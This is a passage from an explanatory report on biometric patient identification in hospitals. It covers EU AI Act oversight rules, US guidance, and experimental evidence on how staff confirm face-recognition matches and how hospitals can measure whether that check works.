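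The draft guidelines make this argument difficult for a system that proposes a name, because they treat a task as preparatory only if its output is general information. A system that produces "a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case" does not qualify. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines call for a narrow reading of the exemptions. But suppliers make the first assessment themselves. They must document it and register the system in an EU database, where a hospital can look it up before buying. The authorities can reclassify a system that was wrongly assessed, and can fine a supplier that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

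The two-person rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. It has no exception for medical emergencies. A doctor can still treat an unconscious patient, because the rule restricts only actions based on the identification. She can give blood that is safe for an unknown patient, but must wait for a second person to confirm the match before relying on the allergy list in the matched record. Finding someone with the right training could take time at night in a small hospital.

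A system outside this category can still be high-risk for another reason. According to the European Commission's summary page for its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the Act also covers safety components of certain regulated products that need a third-party assessment, and medical devices are among those products. A face check that prevents a radiotherapy machine from treating the wrong patient might qualify. Staff would then have to be able to stay aware of automation bias, but the two-person rule would not apply. A check-in tool sold only for convenience would not qualify, because 2026 amendments to the Act limit safety components to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property.

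### When the rules start

Those amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, also postponed the high-risk rules. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the rules for remote biometric identification apply from 2 December 2027, and those for safety components from 2 August 2028. So as of October 2026, the AI Act doesn't yet require any hospital to have two people confirm a match.

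Hospitals with older systems may have longer to comply. The rules will cover a system already in use on 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private hospital that installs a face search in November 2027 could use it for years without the two-person rule, although a major update to the algorithm might count as a significant change. Whether a public hospital has to meet the 2030 deadline may depend on whether it counts as a public authority.

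Hospitals that use any AI system, including a palm scanner that only verifies identity, must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, which includes awareness of the harm AI can cause. The Omnibus weakened this duty, which previously required hospitals to ensure a sufficient level of literacy.

The interpretation of the three cases could also change. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, the consultation on the draft guidelines closed on 23 July 2026 and the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines are not law, but regulators will use them as a starting point. A hospital example in the final version would settle much of the doubt about unconscious patients.

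### What US guidance recommends

US guidance covers more of the situations in which a hospital identifies patients, but most of it is voluntary. The federal office for health information technology (ONC) based its *SAFER Guide 6. Patient Identification* (2025) on expert opinion and evidence available in 2024. Weatherford and colleagues, who describe the revision, say that hospitals in a Medicare programme have had to assess themselves against the SAFER Guides every year since 2022. Hospitals can see from the assessment where they fall short, but most of the practices remain recommendations.

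The guide grades each practice by the kind of support behind it.

| Grade | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Law or regulation mandates it | Temporary IDs for patients whom staff cannot register under their legal names |
| Strong | Studies show improvements associated with it | Patient photographs, electronic wristband checks, monitoring for identification errors |
| Medium | Common sense, expert opinion or reports of harm without it | Biometrics at registration and before selected care |
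| Low | High-performing organisations commonly use it | None in this guide |

A practice can be graded "medium" without any study showing that it reduces errors, so the grade doesn't mean that researchers measured a medium-sized benefit from biometrics. It fits the radiotherapy and check-in evidence, which shows that biometric systems often recognise the right patient but not how many wrong-patient errors they prevent. Photographs have better support, including large hospital studies that counted wrong-patient orders. But even a "strong" grade requires only evidence of an association, not a randomised trial.

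None of the guide's 14 recommendations specifically covers how staff should confirm a biometric match. Weatherford and colleagues suggest combining biometrics with other identifying data at registration and at the bedside, which would help if staff obtained that data independently. They also warn that face recognition may be less accurate for Black patients and that privacy laws can restrict biometric identification, so hospitals should consider which biometrics will work for their patients.

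For an unconscious patient, the requirement for temporary IDs may matter more than the advice on biometrics. A temporary ID lets staff open a record, label samples and order drugs without knowing her name, then merge that record with her permanent one once they are sure who she is. They can therefore begin treatment without accepting a doubtful match.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, requires staff to use at least two identifiers before they give drugs or blood, take samples or provide other treatment. A name and date of birth are enough, but a room number doesn't count. Weatherford and colleagues describe the US mandate as active verification. This means the patient states her name and date of birth herself, rather than agreeing when the nurse reads them out. Weatherford and colleagues add that staff make mistakes with active verification and sometimes skip it.

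After a false match at check-in, how staff obtain the identifiers matters more than how many they use. A nurse who compares the name and birth date on the wristband with the drug order has used two identifiers, but both came from the record that the system wrongly opened. If the nurse asks the patient to state their name and birth date, the answers come from the patient rather than from that record.

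### Green's case against relying on oversight

Rules like these assume that a person can catch the system's mistakes. Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher who studies algorithms and public policy, challenged that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after reviewing 41 policies. His argument has four main steps:

1. Many policies allow governments to use algorithms in important decisions on condition that a person oversees them.
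2. This condition protects the public only if the person can recognise and correct the algorithm's mistakes.
3. Research suggests that people cannot do this reliably. They follow wrong advice, override correct advice and judge an algorithm's quality poorly.
4. The promise of oversight nevertheless makes the algorithm seem safe to adopt, and shifts blame for its mistakes to the person overseeing it.

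Green concludes that policies requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed systems. He wants agencies to show, before they use an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that people can oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives should then be able to review that evidence.

The third step of Green's argument is the most open to dispute in a hospital. Much of his evidence comes from predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, whereas a clerk can often find out who a patient is by asking. The face-matching experiments support Green if the clerk only compares two faces, but they don't show how well a clerk would do who also had the patient's answers. His argument is stronger for an unconscious patient, since staff may have little except the face and the photograph.

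The fourth step applies to hospitals more directly. A manager may accept a looser threshold, or never ask the vendor about it, because staff confirm every match. When a wrong match gets through, the log will record which clerk pressed the button but may not record who chose the threshold. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, people who work in AI governance say that oversight can't solve every problem and depends on training and authority. A clerk needs that authority to stop a match while people are waiting in line.

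Critics of Green could reply that a hospital can test whether its staff catch wrong matches before it relies on them. Green already asks for such evidence in his proposal, so he and his critics could agree on the test and still disagree about what a hospital should do without one. Under his proposal, a hospital with no evidence should not count staff confirmation as a safeguard. Article 14 requires effective oversight but does not explicitly require a hospital to measure how many wrong matches its staff accept.

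Testing how well staff catch wrong matches is hard because wrong matches are rare. If one match in 10,000 is wrong, a hospital would have to examine about 600,000 matches to see how staff handled 60 wrong ones. It could plant wrong matches in a training session, but staff would then see them far more often than in normal work and would probably catch a larger share. A good result would therefore be less conclusive than a poor one, which would be a good reason not to rely on the check.

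If staff accept a fifth of wrong matches, the hospital also needs to compare that result with how often they pick the wrong name from a list when they have no biometric system. If the biometric system and its reviewers together match fewer patients to the wrong record than the old method did, imperfect oversight is a reason to improve the check, but not necessarily to remove the system.

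## Designing a confirmation step that can catch a wrong match

A hospital can strengthen staff confirmation without buying a better algorithm, for example by changing the order in which staff see information or by sending them fewer matches to review. Most experiments on these designs used volunteers outside hospitals, and each design can fail in a different way.

### Asking the patient before showing the match

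The simplest change is to hide the match until the patient has said who she is. The software scans her face or palm but shows no name. The clerk asks for her full name and date of birth and types in the answers. The software compares them with the matched record and keeps the record closed if they differ. The clerk can't read the details aloud for the patient to agree with, because they aren't on the screen.

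The magazine *Australian Pharmacist* warns that patients are likely to say yes to questions such as "Are you Mr Smith?" even when the details are wrong. Ausmed, a training company, adds that anxious patients may nod at something incorrect. RACGP's *Core module*, part of the Australian standards for general practices, requires staff to ask patients to state at least three identifiers, such as full name, date of birth and address. None of these sources reports how many errors its guidance prevents.

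Asking takes a few seconds, and people in the queue may overhear the answers. A bigger problem is that staff don't always ask. In *Personnel's Experiences of Phlebotomy Practices after Participating in an Educational Intervention Programme* (2014), staff who take blood said checking the identity of someone they knew could feel unnecessary or embarrassing. They also had difficulty identifying immigrants, children and people with dementia.

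A biometric match could make asking patients for their identifying details seem even less necessary. *An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning* (2020) compared two wards at a UK teaching hospital. Nurses without scanners checked the identity of 35 of 47 patients, always by reading the wristband. Nurses with scanners checked all 43 of their patients, 40 of them electronically, but also checked only 13 of those 40 manually. Scanning increased the number of checks but largely replaced manual ones. Keeping the screen blank until the clerk types the patient's answer makes the question harder to skip, but the clerk could still copy the details from a letter or wristband printed from the wrong record.

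A patient's answer can also differ from the record for harmless reasons. She may give the name she uses every day, which Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust's *Policy to Identify All Patients* forbids staff to use as an identifier. Staff should therefore ask another question before concluding that the match is wrong.

### Judging the faces before seeing the answer

The clerk could also compare the faces and record her judgment before she sees the software's decision. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 86 people in Germany. Each participant judged 40 pairs of faces without help, 40 with the software's answer beside them, and 40 in which they judged first. When they judged first, participants saw the software's answer only if they had disagreed with it, and they could then change their minds. The software was right on 92.5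 percent of pairs.

When people judged each pair before seeing the software's answer, 93.2 percent of their answers were correct. This was slightly more accurate than the software alone, but not significantly more accurate than when people saw its answer straight away. On the pairs that the software got wrong, judging first lowered accuracy.

| When people saw the software's answer | Share of its mistakes they agreed with (calculated from the published figures) |
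|---|---|
| With the faces | 28% |
| Not yet (first judgment) | 26% |
| After disagreeing with it (final decision) | 38% |

Participants made the same mistake as the software on 26 percent of these pairs, so no disagreement prompted a second look. On another 12 percent, they were right at first but changed their minds when they saw the software's answer.

Kokje and colleagues suggest that delayed answers may suit health care, where scepticism is valuable. Their results support a stricter version, in which a clerk who has judged two faces to be different can't withdraw that judgment after seeing the match and has to ask the patient a question. Under that rule, only the 26 percent would have got through. The rule would take up staff time, because participants' first judgments also disagreed with 10.6 percent of the software's correct answers. At that rate, staff would question about 1,060 of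 every 10,000 correctly matched patients. The real number could be quite different, since half the pairs in the experiment showed different people.

Letting staff choose when to see the answer doesn't seem to help. In another experiment in the same paper, 80 people could ask for the answer and did so on about 27 percent of pairs. They apparently asked when they were unsure and then tended to follow the answer, but their overall accuracy didn't improve.

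Hiding the answer is also harder in a hospital than in an experiment. If the system shows the clerk only pairs it has matched, she knows its answer before she looks. To hide it, the hospital would have to mix in pairs the system has rejected, which would take more of her time.

### Reviewing only some matches

Staff may catch more errors if they review fewer matches and each one is more likely to be wrong. There is some evidence that software can identify such matches. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) used an open face recognition model that got 14 of 198 pairs wrong, mostly pairs with similarity scores close to the threshold. They suggest having people review only the pairs near the threshold, but they didn't test the idea.

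In a test with 75 participants, showing people the software's match score raised their accuracy by about 1 percentage point and made them more certain, but it didn't help them notice the software's mistakes. A score therefore seems more useful for choosing which matches staff review than for helping them decide.

The following comparison shows what selective review could gain. All the numbers in it are assumptions.

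| | Review every match | Review the lowest-scoring 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Matches reviewed in a year | 50,000 | 2,500 |
| Wrong matches among them | 50 | 40 |
| Share of those that staff catch | 50% | 80% |
| Wrong matches caught | 25 | 32 |
| Wrong matches missed, including any not reviewed | 25 | 18 |

Selective review catches more errors here because staff have time to check each match properly and because 40 of the 50 errors have low scores. If only 25 errors had low scores, staff would catch 20, fewer than if they reviewed everything. A hospital therefore has to find out how many of its own errors have low scores before it stops reviewing high-scoring matches.

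Some wrong matches, such as those caused by twins or enrolment mistakes, will always score well, so a hospital also needs to choose which matches to check by how much harm an error would do. It could require an independent check before every transfusion, chemotherapy session or operation, whatever the score, and whenever staff enrol a patient or merge two records.

Some hospitals already use human review when merging records. In an article in Electronic Health Reporter, Harris Data Integrity Solutions says it reviewed 137,080 pairs of possible duplicate records and changed another supplier's decision on 9.1 percent of them. It says this avoided 512 overlays. The company sells this kind of review, and its review compared records, not faces.

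### Averaging a person's rating with the software's score

If the clerk rates a pair of faces before seeing the match, the system can average her rating with its own score. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues worked out when this helps in *Unlocking the power of partnership* (2025). They used existing ratings from 73 people, including 27 forensic face examiners and 32 students, who had viewed 84 pairs for 30 seconds each. Half the pairs showed the same person. The scale ran from 1 ("sure they are the same person") to 5 ("sure they are different people").

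The researchers ran a face recognition network on the same pairs and converted its scores to the same range. If *s* measures how different the software finds two faces, then

scaled score = 1 + 4 × (*s* − lowest *s*) ÷ (highest *s* − lowest *s*)

Suppose the software scores a pair 1.4, but the clerk notices that the ears differ and scores it 4. The average is 2.7. If the hospital treats an average above 2.5 as doubtful, she has to ask the patient a question. If she had scored the pair 3, the average would have been 2.2 and the match would have stood.

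Phillips and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, a score on which guessing gives 0.5 and perfect performance gives 1.

| Who judged the pairs | Average AUC | Lowest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| Software averaged with each of the 73 people | 0.962 | 0.874 |
| Software averaged only with people of similar accuracy, and otherwise used alone | 0.969 | 0.947 |

Averaging the software's judgments with each person's improved the overall result, but 18 of the 73 combinations did worse than the software alone. Averaging generally helped when the person's AUC was within about 0.092 of the software's, so adding someone who scored 0.855 could still improve on software that scored 0.947. When the gap was larger, the person's mistakes usually outweighed what they noticed that the software had missed.

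The researchers chose the 0.092 cut-off using the same 73 people, so the 0.969 average probably overstates how well the method works. But they found the same pattern in a second test with 184 people and 20 difficult pairs, where people could be less accurate than the software by an even wider margin and still help.

The age of the software matters more. The network in the main test dates from 2015, and people have less room to improve on a better one. If a modern system scored 0.999, averaging in a reviewer's judgment could raise that by at most 0.001, but a poor reviewer could still lower it a lot.

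A hospital would also have to test each clerk to decide whether to include her ratings, and a test of 84 pairs at 30 seconds each would take 42 minutes. Averaging even a good clerk's ratings with the software's can still let a false match through. If lower scores mean the same person, and the software gives a false match a 1 while she gives it a 4, the average is 2.5 and the match is accepted. A safer rule would send any pair she rates as different for another check, whatever the average.

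### Planting false matches as a test

Staff seldom find out when they have accepted a wrong match, but they soon find out when they have rejected a correct one, because the patient can prove who she is. *You shall not pass* (2020), a study of fake IDs, describes the same imbalance in feedback among airport staff and liquor store cashiers. A hospital could correct this imbalance by planting false matches and telling staff whether they caught them.

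Many airports do something similar with threat image projection, which inserts a stored picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this shows screeners threats more often, gives them feedback and measures their performance. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

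In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planting extra targets helps people find real ones. In one experiment, 81 students searched for a T or an O among similar shapes, and planted targets raised the share of real targets they found from 68.7 to 74.4 percent. Most of the gain came from the letter used in 80 percent of the planted trials, which rose from 70.5 to 78.9 percent. The other letter's rise, from 66.9 to 69.9 percent, could be due to chance. A hospital that plants false matches would therefore probably have to make them resemble the false matches its system actually produces, which are close lookalikes.

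Even then, the benefit may not carry over to faces. In another experiment, Becker and colleagues tracked students' eyes and found that planted targets helped the students look in the right place, but didn't significantly reduce how often they looked straight at a target and failed to recognise it. A clerk comparing two photographs has nothing to search for, so when she misses a false match, she makes the kind of mistake that planted targets didn't significantly reduce.

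Planted tests could also harm patients. At an airport, the planted weapon exists only on the screen, but if a hospital plants another patient's record and the clerk accepts it, a nurse might treat the patient from that record. The software would have to end the test before any record opened, and hospitals should never run a test on an emergency patient. Real lookalikes would make the best tests, but they are other patients, who haven't agreed to let a hospital use their faces and records this way. Photographs of volunteers would avoid that problem.

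Staff might also start to assume that every odd match is a test. Suppose a hospital makes one in every 200 matches a deliberately wrong one, and 1 in 10,000 real matches is wrong. A clerk would then see about 50 tests for each real error. Whenever she rejects a match, the software has to show immediately whether it was a test, so that she follows up the real ones. If managers punish staff for failing tests, she may reject more correct matches to protect herself.

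A hospital could avoid most of these risks by testing staff away from patients. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, with 102 students, one block of 50 extra trials with feedback worked about as well as planted trials scattered through the task. A clerk could do a similar short session at the start of a shift, with no patient waiting and no live record involved. The experiment doesn't show whether the benefit would last the whole shift.

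### A safe route for "cannot confirm"

If a clerk can choose only "same" or "different", she has to guess when she is unsure. If "different" also means ten minutes of extra work while people wait, she will probably guess "same". A "cannot confirm" button gives her a third choice, but she will use it only if the next step is quick.

For most patients, the clerk can next ask another question. HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in England, says staff should use a patient's NHS number alongside other identifiers such as name, date of birth and address. If the answers match only one record, the clerk opens it by hand and notes why. If they don't, she creates a temporary record so that treatment can begin while a colleague finds out who the patient is.

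In an emergency, staff should go straight to the temporary record and treat the patient as someone whose history they don't know. Ausmed notes that staff may have only a medical number and gender for an unconscious patient, so they depend on earlier documentation and careful handovers. Using a temporary record is also risky because doctors can't see the patient's allergies or medicines. The temporary record must later be merged with the permanent one, and a wrong merge creates an overlay, so the merge needs an independent check, which staff can do after the emergency.

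Patients who decline biometrics also need a manual route. Someone who refuses a face scan may still be willing to give her name, so ordinary questions are usually enough. If the questions take much longer than a scan, patients have little real choice, and staff have a reason to press them to accept the scan. *Training and tools can stop duplicate medical records* advises hospitals not to rely solely on biometrics at registration. Using the manual route regularly also keeps staff in practice for days when the scanner fails.

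### Two workflows after the same false match

Suppose face recognition again matches Ms Adams to Ms Baker's record. In one clinic, the clerk compares Adams's new photograph with Baker's stored one. In another, the screen stays blank while Adams states her date of birth, and the software compares it with the date in Baker's record.

Imagine that each clinic has 100 false matches like this one. All the rates that follow are assumptions. Clerks who compare photographs accept 40 percent of the false matches. In the other clinic, clerks skip the question 10 percent of the time and open the record anyway. When they do ask, the date always exposes the error, which is nearly true for strangers but not for twins. Then

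wrong records opened after comparing photographs = 100 × 0.40 = 40

wrong records opened after asking for the date = 100 × 0.10 = 10

A clinic that did both would open only 100 × 0.40 × 0.10 = 4 wrong records, if the two checks failed independently.

The advantage of asking depends on where the date comes from. If the clerk copies it from a wristband printed from Baker's record, it will agree with Baker's record no matter who is standing at the desk. If this happens in a share *r* of cases, then

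share of false matches that pass the date check = *r* + (1 − *r*) × 0.10

| Dates copied from the wrong record (*r*) | False matches that pass the date check | False matches that pass both checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 |
| 20% | 28 | 11 |
| 50% | 55 | 22 |
| All | 100 | 40 |

When every date comes from the wrong record, the clinic does two checks but gets only the protection of comparing photographs.

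An earlier mistake can defeat checks of both the photograph and the date of birth. Suppose a clerk accepts Baker's record for Adams, replaces the photograph with a new one of Adams, and "corrects" the date of birth to the one Adams gives. At the next visit, Adams's face and birth date will both match Baker's record, and every such error will pass however carefully staff check. To catch these errors, staff would need information the clerk didn't change, such as the patient number on an old letter Adams has brought.

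Asking catches more wrong matches than comparing photographs, but it takes longer. If one match in 1,000 is wrong, 100,000 matches will include about 100 false ones. If asking takes 10 seconds longer per match, it adds about 278 hours of staff time over those 100,000 matches. It also prevents 30 more wrong records from opening, which works out to about 9 extra hours for each one prevented.

### What a hospital should measure

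The easiest figure to collect is how often staff agree with the system, since the log already records it, but it can't show whether the check works. Suppose three clerks each handle 10,000 matches, of which 10 are wrong. The first accepts every match and so agrees with the system 100% of the time. The second rejects only the 10 wrong matches, while the third rejects 10 correct matches and accepts all the wrong ones, yet both agree with the system 99.9% of the time.

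| Clerk | Correct matches rejected | Wrong matches caught | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 of 10 | 100% |
| Checks carefully | 50 | 9 of 10 | 99.4% |
| Rejects a few at random | 59 | 0 of 10 | 99.4% |

Of the three clerks, the one who protects nobody has the highest agreement rate. The other two have equal rates, but only one of them catches errors.

Performance on correct matches is also a poor guide to how well staff catch wrong ones. *Understanding face matching* reports that people who are good at recognising genuine pairs are not generally better at noticing mismatches. In some studies, long sessions, time pressure or lack of sleep made people worse at noticing mismatches in particular. A clerk's agreement rate could therefore stay the same through a night shift while she misses more and more errors.

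The number of overrides is just as ambiguous. In an experiment described in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode an AI system's advice in 30.5 percent of trials. They overrode correct advice in 20.8 percent of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7 percent, so an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. A hospital needs to count both the cases where staff accept wrong advice and the cases where they reject correct advice, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls over-reliance and under-reliance.

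| Measure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| False matches caught | Count rejected matches that later evidence shows were wrong |
| False matches missed | Check a random sample of accepted matches against evidence from outside the record |
| Correct matches rejected | Count rejected matches that later evidence shows were right |
| Overrides | Record the reason for each one and whether the system was right |
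| Time taken | Time ordinary confirmations and "cannot confirm" cases separately |
| Results by patient group | Calculate every other measure for each group |

False matches that staff miss are the hardest to count. If a hospital checks 3,000 accepted matches and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. The hospital can find errors faster by also checking matches with low scores or recently changed birth dates. It should report that sample separately, because errors will be more common there than among matches overall.

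A good average can also hide a bad result for a small group. If staff catch 88 of 90 wrong matches for adults but only 2 of 10 for children, they still catch 90 percent overall. The groups should also include patients who can't speak or who don't share a language with staff, because asking questions is least reliable for them. Rejections of correct matches should be compared across groups too. If staff reject correct matches more often for one ethnic group, its members will wait longer on average, even if none of them ever gets the wrong record.
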